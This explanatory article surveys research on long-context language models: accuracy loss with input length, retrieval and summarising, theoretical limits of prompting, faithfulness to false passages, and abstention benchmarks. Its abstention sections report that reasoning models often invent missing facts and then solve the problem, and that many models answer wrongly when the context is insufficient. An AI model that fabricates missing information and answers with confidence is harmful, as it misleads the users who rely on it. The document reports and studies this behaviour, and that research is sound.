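This is strong evidence that length can hurt a model that has no trouble finding the facts, but it comes from small, old models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did much better with the blank spaces. Both always added the variables correctly, and Gemini even improved at school mathematics. Du and colleagues didn't test whether these larger models could recite the facts, because some of them occasionally refused. Even a model that can recite a passage on request may not use it while solving a problem.

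One of their experiments suggests that this distinction matters. They had Mistral copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score in school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The same method raised GPT-4o's scores on two RULER tasks by up to 4 points.

Newer and larger models still show some of this effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad-style mathematics problems either alone or with other material in the context. With the extra material, their scores fell by 9 to 15 percent. They also reasoned much less, writing up to 74 percent fewer reasoning tokens on average. So part of the decline may come from models reasoning less when the prompt is long, which developers could presumably correct in training.

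*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the opposite view from Du and colleagues. It tests models on inputs of up to a million characters, using a version of NoLiMa in which they must cite the sentence that supports their answer. The disagreement is partly about which tasks to study. Du and colleagues put the facts where they were easiest to find, so models could hardly miss them, whereas NoLiMa makes the facts hard to find.

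Results from Kinderman and colleagues suggest that both problems are large. They had Nemotron answer MuSiQue questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It gave the exact answer 6.8 percent of the time without articles, 16.9 percent with passages from the best search method they tried, and 47.5 percent with precisely the right passages. Better search could add about 30 points, but more than half of the answers would still not match. The scoring accepts only exact matches, so some of those answers are probably right but worded differently.

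### Scores at a million tokens and beyond

Developers ran most of the tests of very long windows on their own models. Mirendil reports that Fern scores 100 percent on single-fact search at 10 million tokens. The reported score falls to 90 percent on multi-key retrieval, where the text contains many similar facts and the question asks for one of them, and to 45 percent on multi-step questions. So at that length, Fern finds a single fact much more reliably than it combines several.

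Subquadratic reports that Savant scores 92.6 percent on RULER at 4 million tokens. The score averages 13 tasks, several of them simple searches, so it could hide weak results on the harder ones. The company's comparison has no RULER scores for other models because their windows are too short for the test. On AA-LCR, which requires reasoning across several documents, Savant scored 84.5 percent, only slightly higher than GPT-6 Luna (84.2) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (82.2), even though its window is four times as long as theirs.

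Anthropic uses GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI created. The input is a long list of links between nodes in a network. In the "parents" task, the model lists every node that links directly to a given one. In the "BFS" (breadth-first search) task, it starts at one node and follows links outward for several steps, so an early mistake can make later steps wrong. The F1 score is higher when the model lists more of the right nodes and fewer wrong ones. Agentpedia gives the following scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the June 2026 model that shares its weights with Fable 5.

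| Model | BFS, 256,000 tokens | BFS, 1 million tokens | Parents, 1 million tokens |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |

With a million tokens of input, Mythos 5 is nearly perfect on tasks that take one step and much worse on tasks that take several. It lost 13 percent of its BFS score when the input grew fourfold, and the weaker Opus 4.8 lost 21 percent. Anthropic has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2, which may do better.

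*ATLAS* (2026) compares many models by the same method, averaging each model's scores over inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and again over inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. For 11 of 15 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, the average fell by less than 25 percent from the shorter range to the longer one. For other models it fell by between 19.8 and 60.5 percent. The longer range includes the short inputs, so the drop at a million tokens is probably bigger. The decline often varied as much between abilities within one model as it did between models.

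Many companies don't fill the context windows they pay for. Alex Whedon, Subquadratic's chief executive, told Kyt Dotson of SiliconANGLE (2026) that his customers typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens even when the model accepts a million. He also said that their applications often improve when they supply much more. That may be true, but he has a commercial interest in saying so, because his company sells a model with a very long window.

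### Keeping the window short

The common alternative to a long input is to put less text in the window, but every way of doing this loses some information. In retrieval, a separate program usually chooses the passages. Kinderman and colleagues instead ranked passages of about 140 tokens using the language model's own internal numbers. On NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens, a small Nemotron model scored 1.0 percent with the whole text in its window and 24.8 percent with only the selected passages. For inputs of about 32,000 tokens or more, retrieval also took less computation than reading the whole text.

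Retrieval loses every passage that the search misses. When Kinderman and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for MuSiQue questions, their best model put all the necessary passages in its top ten only 14.4 percent of the time. Selecting more passages helps until the irrelevant ones start to lower the score. Retrieval also suits questions whose answer lies in a few places, and a small set of passages can't show how a character changes over a novel. On HELMET, a set of question-answering tasks of up to 128,000 tokens, reading the full text was still a strong method, though retrieval did slightly better.

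Compaction loses the exact wording and most of the detail of old turns, and the model has to write the summary before it sees the later questions. LLMLingua-2, a related method, shortens a prompt by deleting the words a small model rates as dispensable. On the RULER task in the table above, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 86.4 to 56.2 percent at 4,000 tokens and from 71.4 to 46.6 percent at 64,000. A good summary by a strong model should do better, but it can still leave out an unremarkable number that a later answer depends on.

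Losing detail can help, though, when a session has gone wrong. The Hacker News user who coined "context rot" regularly had the model summarise a session, then started a new one from the summary to get rid of the dead ends.

An agent can also write notes to a file and reread them later. The original documents stay on disk, so it can go back to them for anything the notes leave out. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 uses its own notes to improve its work over millions of tokens. But notes help only if the agent opens them at the right moment. Anthropic's system card lists among Mythos 5's shortcomings a case where the model risked disrupting a meeting because it hadn't checked its memory, which contained a solution.

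Giving subtasks to separate agents keeps each agent's window short. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, jc-aiwiki lists a score of 88.0 percent for one copy of Mythos 5 and 93.3 percent for several working together. Several agents can also do more searching in total, so shorter windows may explain only part of the gain. However, the main agent sees only what the others report. If one agent reads a contract and another reads the invoices, both may miss that an invoiced price differs from the contract price, and the main agent can notice only if both reports mention the price.

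Having the model copy out relevant quotations before answering loses the least information, because the full text stays in the window. Anthropic recommended this in 2024, but it also saves the least computation, since the model still has to read everything once.

### Architecture or training?

Amodei attributed the decline to training on short texts, a problem that would be fairly easy to fix. The other possible explanation is that attention works less well over long inputs. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) lists causes of both kinds, including biased training data, position encoding and attention spread over too many tokens.

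The argument against the architecture starts from the softmax function, which divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a match score of 10, and $n$ irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token's share is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n}.$$

| Irrelevant tokens | Share of the relevant token |
|--:|--:|
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
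| 1,000,000 | 2% |

The relevant token matches as well in the last row as in the first, but its share of the attention has almost vanished. But the score needed to keep a given share grows only with the logarithm of $n$. With a score of 17.0 instead of 10, the relevant token would get 96 percent of the attention even among a million others. Training can teach a model to make sharper matches, so the softmax makes long inputs harder to use but doesn't set a firm limit. Sharp matches are easier to make when the question repeats the words of the passage, which may be why scores on NoLiMa fall so much faster than scores on simple searches.

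In the experiment with masked filler, the filler received no attention, so spreading of attention can't explain the drop. Only the distance between the facts and the question had changed. Du and colleagues trace the drop to a bias toward certain positions, which models acquire in training. Most current models encode position by rotating queries and keys through an angle set by the token's position, so how strongly two tokens match depends partly on the distance between them. Large distances are rare in training. A text of 32,000 tokens contains 31,990 pairs that are 10 tokens apart but only 1,000 pairs that are 31,000 apart, and most texts are much shorter than that.

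If rare distances cause the decline, avoiding them should help. A method called STRING does this without changing the model's weights, by replacing large distances with smaller ones that the model saw more often in training. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, STRING raised the NoLiMa score only from 36.7 to 38.0 percent at 4,000 tokens, but from 17.2 to 26.7 percent at 32,000. We would expect this pattern if too little training on large distances caused part of the decline. It can't be the whole cause, since even with STRING the score fell by 30 percent between the two lengths.

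Distance doesn't fully explain the results of Du and colleagues either. When they put the blank spaces before the facts, leaving the facts right next to the question, Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent and Mistral's by up to 17. The spaces could draw attention away from the facts, so a more natural explanation is that attention was spread more thinly.

More direct evidence comes from *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), which compared two kinds of further training on the same hybrid models. Training on chains of reasoning damaged their ability to retrieve facts from long inputs. Training on ordinary instructions mostly preserved that ability and often improved it. The architecture was identical, so the difference must come from the training. The proposed explanation is that each step in a chain of reasoning depends mainly on the steps just before it, so training on such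 chains strengthens short-range connections and weakens long-range ones.

This seems to conflict with ATLAS, in which reasoning models declined less than others. But those models also differ from the others in their data, size and training methods, and ATLAS does not separate the effects of these differences. Reasoning models can also write down what they have found before they use it, much like the models that recited the facts first.

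Training seems to explain a good part of the decline, so Amodei is probably right that developers can reduce it. They haven't done so already partly because the computation needed to train on long texts with full attention grows quadratically with length, as it does for reading them. Subquadratic says its attention method, which needs less computation, let it train Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens. But Fern's score of 45 percent on multi-step questions suggests that a model can learn to find facts across a very long window well before it learns to reason with them.

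## What can a prompt not supply?

In some problems, a few sentences contain everything that determines the answer, so the model doesn't have to search a long context window. These problems are a good test of how much context alone can help.

### Problems that state everything

One example is the tiling problem that models from OpenAI and Google missed at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is far harder. It concerns the zeta function, which for $s > 1$ is the sum

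$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every point where the function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The statement is short and has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, but nobody could prove it for 167 years.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files were checked successfully. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the statement and the ordinary rules of mathematics were enough to determine the answer. Earlier models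 could read the same statement but couldn't prove it, because they lacked ability rather than facts.

Context still helped. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond what Alpöge had planned. Such guidance adds no logical information, since the answer already follows from the problem statement, but it narrows the search. A model can fail to find the answer even when the context is sufficient, because sufficiency depends only on the text. To learn how much the guidance contributed, someone would have to give it to an older model and withhold it from the new one.

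A model can also produce something too long for its own context window. The proof runs to about 17 million lines, or 170 million tokens at ten tokens a line, well above the 100 million that Magic announced for its model. A shorter version of the proof followed five days later.

### What a prefix can't change

Theorists have asked whether there are things no prompt could get a model with fixed weights to do. Two of their results seem to contradict each other.

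*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies prefixes, meaning anything that comes before the user's input. A prefix can be ordinary text or a set of numbers that researchers tune by gradient descent and feed directly into the model's layers. Tuned prefixes are more powerful than text because their numbers don't have to correspond to any word, so any limit on them also applies to text.

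In the earlier example about Maria's violin, an attention head working on "it" gave 80 percent of its attention to "violin" and 5 percent to "case". Now suppose a prefix takes a share $a_0$ of that attention. The prefix adds to the total that the softmax function divides by, but doesn't affect how well the other tokens match, so the share of each of the user's tokens falls from $a_i$ to

$$a_i' = (1 - a_0)\,a_i.$$

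If the prefix takes half the attention, "violin" gets 40 percent and "case" gets 2.5 percent. The ratio is still 16 to 1, and no prefix can make this head prefer "case". For a prefix of one token with value $v_0$, the head's output becomes

$$a_0 v_0 + (1 - a_0)\sum_i a_i v_i,$$

so the prefix can only pull the output toward $v_0$, whatever the user wrote.

This argument covers a single layer. The next layer receives numbers that the prefix has already altered, so the prefix can change how that layer divides its attention among the user's tokens, although fine-tuning can change it in more ways. Petrov and colleagues tuned prefixes for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to see whether the limit matters in practice.

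| What the model had learned | New task | Accuracy with a tuned prefix |
|:--|:--|--:|
| Sorting numbers in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Four tasks: sorting either way, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of the four | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper model | Sorting in ascending order, then adding 1 | 93% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper model | Counting how often each number occurs | 1% |

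The first model was able to learn to sort in descending order, since fine-tuning all its weights brought it to 85 percent accuracy. The deeper model had 40 layers, and two layers are enough to count repeats exactly. In these experiments, a prefix could select a skill the model already had, or combine two, but couldn't create a new one.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of the explanation. In its experiments on language models, tuned prefixes changed the attention pattern considerably, especially when long, but still performed badly. This need not contradict the theorem, which allows a prefix to take a large share of the attention and to influence later layers. But it suggests that fixed attention isn't the main reason prefixes fall short in large models.

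In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found a limit on prompting that doesn't depend on attention. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin for each sequence and every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best prediction for another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. They then wanted the networks to predict flips from a different mix of coins, half of which land heads 20 percent of the time and half 80 percent.

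Suppose a coin has shown five heads and two tails. In the new mixture, the odds are 64 to 1 that it is an 80-percent coin, so the chance of another head is 79 percent. The original predictor gives 6/9, or 67 percent. A prefix of six heads would raise this to 12/15, or 80 percent, which is almost right. But if the coin has shown two heads and five tails, the same prefix gives 9/15, or 60 percent, when the right figure is 21 percent. A prefix of flips is evidence for one particular bias, but this task requires the predictor to allow for two.

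No prefix reached the best possible predictions for the mixture of coins, even when Genewein and colleagues tuned the prefix's numbers freely or made it 25 positions long. Changing the model's weights achieved those predictions. But a tuned prefix was enough for a single coin with a bias of 20 percent.

These networks were trained only on coin flips. A language model could read a sentence explaining that there are two kinds of coin, and recent models can do the arithmetic if they reason step by step. So the experiment shows that some tasks are out of reach for a given predictor, but it doesn't show which tasks are out of reach for a model trained on much of the web. Genewein and colleagues accept that it is hard to say what would be truly new to such a model.

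### A model that a prompt can program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that there is a single transformer, with fixed weights, that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. This seems to conflict with the idea that there are things a prompt cannot supply.

The prompt is a program in a very simple language. Its instructions move along two tapes of zeros and ones, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or stop. For example, this program flips one digit:

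1. If the digit is 1, go to step 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Stop.
4. Write 0.
5. Stop.

As the transformer runs the program, it writes out each step and uses attention to look back over these steps and work out the current state of the tapes. Without the written steps, transformers of this kind can't even tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The number of written steps stays fairly small, since a computation that takes $t$ steps on a standard theoretical computer needs at most on the order of $t \log t$ of them.

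The two results are compatible because they concern different weights. Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer's weights by hand so that it would run programs. Those weights already contain all the attention patterns it needs, and the prompt only has to specify which program to run. The sorting model had learned to look for the smallest number first and had no mechanism for running programs. Qiu and colleagues also assume exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the best match, which real models only approximate.

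Petrov and colleagues draw the same distinction. They built a transformer by hand in which one tuned token determines the response to every possible one-token input. The token works as a lookup table, so whoever makes it must already know all the responses. They argue that the limits on prefixes apply to models trained in the ordinary way.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, object that earlier proofs of this kind rely on particular weights that training may never find. Their own proof works for almost any random weights. It shows that an untrained one-layer transformer can approximate any reasonably smooth function when given the right tuned prefix. But the prefix isn't text. It encodes sample values of the function, and the model interpolates between them, so here too somebody has to know many of the answers beforehand.

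### Finding the right prompt

An ordinary trained model can act as a universal computer too. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used automated trial and error to find a system prompt for one of Meta's Llama 4 models. With this prompt, the model correctly applied all 1,857 rules of a simple machine that can run any program. Each rule takes two symbols and produces one or two new ones. At each step, software shows the model the system prompt and the next two symbols of a long string, adds the output to the end of the string, and moves forward one symbol. The string serves as memory and can grow far beyond the context window.

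Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the failures people report can't come from an inherent limit on what language models can compute. In their view, the difficulty is finding a suitable prompt.

This is true in theory but of little help to someone with a hard problem. In this arrangement, Llama 4 does one tiny lookup at a time, and a person or another system has to put the program in the string. A very short program could in principle find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by trying every possible proof in order of length until one passes the checker. But there are more than $10^{30}$ strings of just 100 zeros and ones, and a proof of the hypothesis would be vastly longer. Writing a program that finds the proof in a reasonable time would require much of the mathematical insight that the model was supposed to provide.

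Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of reasonable length for a given model and task is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, but good prompts may still be easy to find in the cases people care about.

Yu and colleagues also proved that text prompts of reasonable length can't get a fixed transformer to solve every task. Part of the reason is that there are far more possible answers than prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens and $10^{100}$ answers of twenty. If the model always gives its most likely answer, each prompt yields one answer to a given question, so ten-token prompts can produce at most about one in $10^{50}$ of the possible answers. Nearly all of those possible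 answers are gibberish, however, so this limit matters less than it seems.

If a prompt is long enough, the question barely affects the answer, and the model responds in nearly the same way to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. How long the prompt must be varies by model. Current models can usually answer a question at the end of 100,000 tokens, so their threshold must be high.

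Yu and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the earlier theorem, because Qiu and colleagues constructed a special transformer. That transformer can also write as many intermediate steps as it needs, whereas Yu and colleagues score the model on giving the answer directly.

### What nobody has written down

A more capable model can infer some of the information missing from its prompt, but only if the prompt or the model's training points to it. Edward Yang's *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* gives a small example from programming.

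A user asks a coding agent for a simple calculator. The user would be baffled if the agent also built a test suite, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data. But if the user planned to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Because the request is the same in both cases, a senior engineer would work out what the project is for and what it therefore needs, rather than just follow the instruction as a helpful assistant does.

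The user could tell the model to act like a senior engineer, but that wouldn't give it the knowledge such a person relies on. A senior engineer who has just joined a company to lead a large project doesn't start by writing code. The first weeks go to reading documents, talking to people and doing small starter tasks. Yang considers three ways in which a model might build up the same context:

- People write down the background of the project, and a smart model infers whatever they left out. They have to do this again for every project.
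- People write general instructions for finding things out. These are reusable, but general advice is less useful than specific advice, and the agent may still have to talk to people.
- The agent works alongside the team and gradually comes to understand the project, as a new employee would. This requires continual learning.

The third way saves the most writing, but it takes time no matter how good the model is, because nobody can know what will happen when a feature goes live until it does. Users would also have to accept a coding agent that asks about the organisation's priorities for the next six months, which few people expect.

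Yang predicted in January 2026 that the length of tasks agents can complete would stop following its trend once those tasks needed more context than the surrounding software could supply while the agent worked. According to METR's measurements, the trend still held in November, with that length doubling about every 3.6 months.

An agent can ask for missing information that somebody knows, but when the person doesn't know either, a quick draft can be more useful than a long list of questions. Suppose a couple ask a model to plan a week in Lisbon without having thought about whether they prefer museums or the beach. If the model asks how many museums they want, they may say five because it sounds reasonable. If it shows them a draft with a museum every morning, they may realise at once that it is too many. The second draft can then draw on a preference that didn't exist when they wrote the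 first prompt.

Facts about the future are missing in a more stubborn way. A baker who is about to open in a new neighbourhood wants to know how many loaves the shop will sell on its first Saturday. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out beforehand, sales of 80 and 120 loaves are equally likely. Then for every model $m$ and every context $c$ available before Saturday, the probability of naming the right number is

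$$P(m, c) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A better model can get closer to this limit but can't exceed it. It can still help by recommending a number that would do reasonably well either way, or by suggesting that the baker take advance orders, which would provide new evidence and change the limit.

### When the context is wrong

Even a complete and detailed context may be false. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on about 4,900 questions, each with a flawed passage and an instruction to use only the information in that passage.

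| Problem with the passage | Questions | Answer counted as right | Result |
|:--|--:|:--|:--|
| The needed fact is missing | 2,400 | "unknown" | 13.6 to 68.4 points below the score with the original passage |
| Two documents contradict each other | 1,500 | "conflict" | Average of 89% for GPT-4 models, 6% for Microsoft's Phi-3 models |
| The passage contradicts well-known facts | 1,000 | The false answer that the passage supports | 47.5% for GPT-4o |

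In one contradictory case, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is named Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in another. In one counterfactual case, a passage describes the magnetic properties of wood, and the question is why a tree branch floats. The model must answer that wood is magnetic to score the point.

The low score in the table's last row shows that GPT-4o followed neither the passage nor its own knowledge consistently, so a user couldn't predict which one an answer came from. Without a passage, it answered 96.3 percent of these school science questions correctly. With a passage that supported a false answer, it chose that answer 47.5 percent of the time, and presumably relied mostly on what it knew the rest of the time. Ming and colleagues count this as a lack of faithfulness, which is fair because the instruction was to rely on the passage, but a pupil doing homework would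 be better served by the unfaithful answers.

A false passage may contain little that gives it away. To make the contradictory pairs, Ming and colleagues had a model rewrite a real passage so that it supported a different answer. When the tested models saw only one passage of a pair, most gave the supported answer at least as often with the invented passage as with the original. Command R, a model from Cohere, gave the supported answer 88 percent of the time with the invented passages and 81 percent with the originals.

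All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such passages better. But following the context more closely isn't always an improvement. CL-bench rewards models for accepting altered facts, which is a weakness when the alteration is a mistake.

A simple calculation shows why no fixed rule works. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model's trained knowledge is right with probability $w$ and the passage with probability $r$, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, exactly one is right, and the probability that it is the passage is

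$$\frac{r(1-w)}{r(1-w) + w(1-r)}.$$

The table gives this probability for a good source (right 95 percent of the time) and a poor one (right 60 percent of the time).

| How often the model's own knowledge is right | Good source | Poor source |
|:--|--:|--:|
| 99%, as for basic science | 16% | 1.5% |
| 90%, as for details of a famous novel | 68% | 14% |
| 50%, as for a company's current policy | 95% | 60% |

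A model that always followed the passage would be wrong most of the time in the first row, even with a good source. A model that always relied on what it learned in training would be wrong 95 percent of the time about the company's policy when a good source contradicted it, and it would make little use of documents written after its training. It would also be useless for a fictional legal system or the rules of a new game, where the user wants the model to take the text as given.

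Telling the models to watch for problems also lowered their scores on sound passages. With the instruction to answer "conflict" if the passage was inconsistent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average fell from 90 to 85 percent, and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their scores on contradictory passages and those with missing facts, but the best score on missing facts was only 71.8 percent.

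Ideally, a model would estimate $r$ for each passage and weigh the passage accordingly. Even a small chance of error matters a great deal, as it did in the number-guessing experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. A model can take clues from a passage's source, its date and its agreement with other passages. But these clues also come from text in the context window, so they can be wrong too. Someone who forges a passage can also forge its date, and three websites may agree only because they copied the same mistake.

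Reliable assurance therefore has to come from a check outside the prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually good example. Nobody has to take Claude's or Alpöge's word for it, because Rubinstein ran the proof through Lean's own checking program and a second one that other people had written independently. Someone still had to confirm that the theorems in the Lean files mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Software tests give programmers a weaker check of this kind. But if the staff handbook gives an office assistant the wrong number of vacation days, no program can detect the error without a better record, and the assistant will probably repeat it until someone in the personnel department notices.

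## How often do models answer when the context is insufficient?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of whether models withhold a definite answer when they should. The paper introduces it with a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but who doesn't mention the dog's weight. A 4-kilogram dog would need 20 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog would need 150, so a model that replies with a single number is guessing.

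The dog's weight is a missing fact that the owner can supply. Other questions are ambiguous. If a document mentions a Mia in New York who plays basketball and a Mia in California who plays volleyball, "What sport does Mia play?" has two good answers, and the model should give both or ask which Mia the user means. A question can also rest on a false premise, as in "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" She won two, so no context could supply the year, and the model should correct the mistake.

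### Deciding whether a context is sufficient

Measuring how often models answer without enough information requires a definition of "enough". In *Sufficient Context*, a study carried out largely at Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that a context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about somebody's birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the passage about magnetic wood in FaithEval would be sufficient. A context that contradicts itself counts as insufficient.

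The definition lets a model combine several facts, but not assume a connection that the text leaves out. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. This is stricter than ordinary conversation, where nearly everyone would say France. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition is more lenient about Mia. That document counts as sufficient because it distinguishes the two women and gives an answer for each, although the user's request is still underspecified.

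People labelled 115 questions and their passages by this definition, without looking at the correct answers. Joren and colleagues made the task hard by including passages closely related to the question that didn't settle it. With instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 93 percent of the time. Just checking whether the correct answer appeared in the passage matched them 81 percent of the time.

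Gemini then labeled whether the context was sufficient for 1,452 questions from three public datasets, with up to 6,000 tokens of passages per question. It was sufficient for 77 percent of the questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the web pages by hand, but for only about 45 percent in MuSiQue and HotpotQA, which have many questions that combine several facts.

### Wrong answers and lucky ones

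Even with sufficient context, models usually gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. With insufficient context, the leading models still answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since guessing on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. In other cases, the model used information from its training that the passages lacked. For example, one question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their other roles, so a model could find the answer only if its training had covered the series.

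Joren and colleagues write in their summary that strong models often give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context is insufficient. The models did better than this suggests on the questions that people had labelled. Of the 115 contexts, 52 were insufficient, and every model abstained on at least half of those 52.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
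|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 78% |

The two statements are compatible. In this sample the models mostly abstained, but when they did answer, all except GPT-4o were usually wrong. The summary is also based on the larger datasets, where models gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that combine several facts, where a missing fact may be harder to notice. This sample has only 52 cases, so each abstention rate could be off by more than ten percentage points. The models of 2024 often answered wrongly when the context was insufficient, but whether they did so more often than they abstained depends on the questions.

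Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when they had passages to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 percent. They suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. These figures are weak evidence for that, because the passages contained the answers to many of the questions, so even a model that behaved perfectly would have abstained less.

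### A rule for when to answer

The obvious remedy is to have a second model check the context and block the answer whenever the context is insufficient. But this would also block the correct answers that models give without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check with the model's own confidence. Let $s$ be 1 if a small model judges the context sufficient and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be the probability that the answering model gives for its answer being right. A logistic regression, a simple statistical method, estimates the chance of a correct answer as

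$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 c)}},$$

with the numbers $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ fitted to earlier questions. The system gives the answer if this estimate is above a threshold and abstains if it is below. A hospital could set a high threshold and accept many abstentions, while somebody writing a pub quiz could set a low one.

On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency check to the confidence score raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by more than 5 points when it answered about 70 percent of the questions. For Gemma, the gain was over 10 points at the strictest thresholds. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4 percent right, the check did not improve accuracy.

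### What reasoning training does to abstention

*Sufficient Context* covers questions about facts in documents. AbstentionBench is much broader, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some of these questions lack necessary facts, are unclear, or rest on false premises. Others have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or have answers that have changed since the model was trained. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't score well on every measure by always abstaining.

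Three of the datasets come from standard tests of mathematics and science. In one original problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will take to have 60. He gains 12 an hour, so it takes five hours. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in problems like this, leaving only "How long will it take before he has 60 snowballs?", which nobody can answer.

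Researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, and counted how often each abstained when it should. A small Llama model judged the replies, and people who checked a sample of its judgements found 88 percent correct. Abstention rates ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstained about equally well on average.

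Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained correctly 24 percent less often on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where they were better at answerable questions. They often made up the missing part of the problem and then solved it.

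Each pair of models shares the same pre-training, so the further training is the likely cause. In another family of models, Tülu 3, abstention also got worse after the last stage of training, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct. Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one dataset. With o1, more reasoning had mixed effects.

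All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the two reasoning models are fairly small. Developers may since have trained their models to handle unanswerable problems better, so the 24 percent figure is weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

### Vague requests from real users

Most people don't write exam questions with a paragraph missing. They write things like "Palo Alto Japanese food". VagueBench tests what newer models do with such requests. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, started with over 100,000 messages to a commercial AI assistant and kept 4,930 that stated clearly what the user wanted. They listed the goals and details in each message, then produced two vaguer versions. For example:

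- **Complete:** "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications"
- **Goal obscured:** "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications"
- **Fully vague:** "Help me work on this article"

On average, the versions with an obscured goal kept 77 percent of the original information, and the fully vague ones kept 19 percent. Seven models received 250 requests in each version, and another model judged whether each first reply was a question or an answer.

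| Model | Asked first, goal obscured | Asked first, fully vague |
|:--|--:|--:|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

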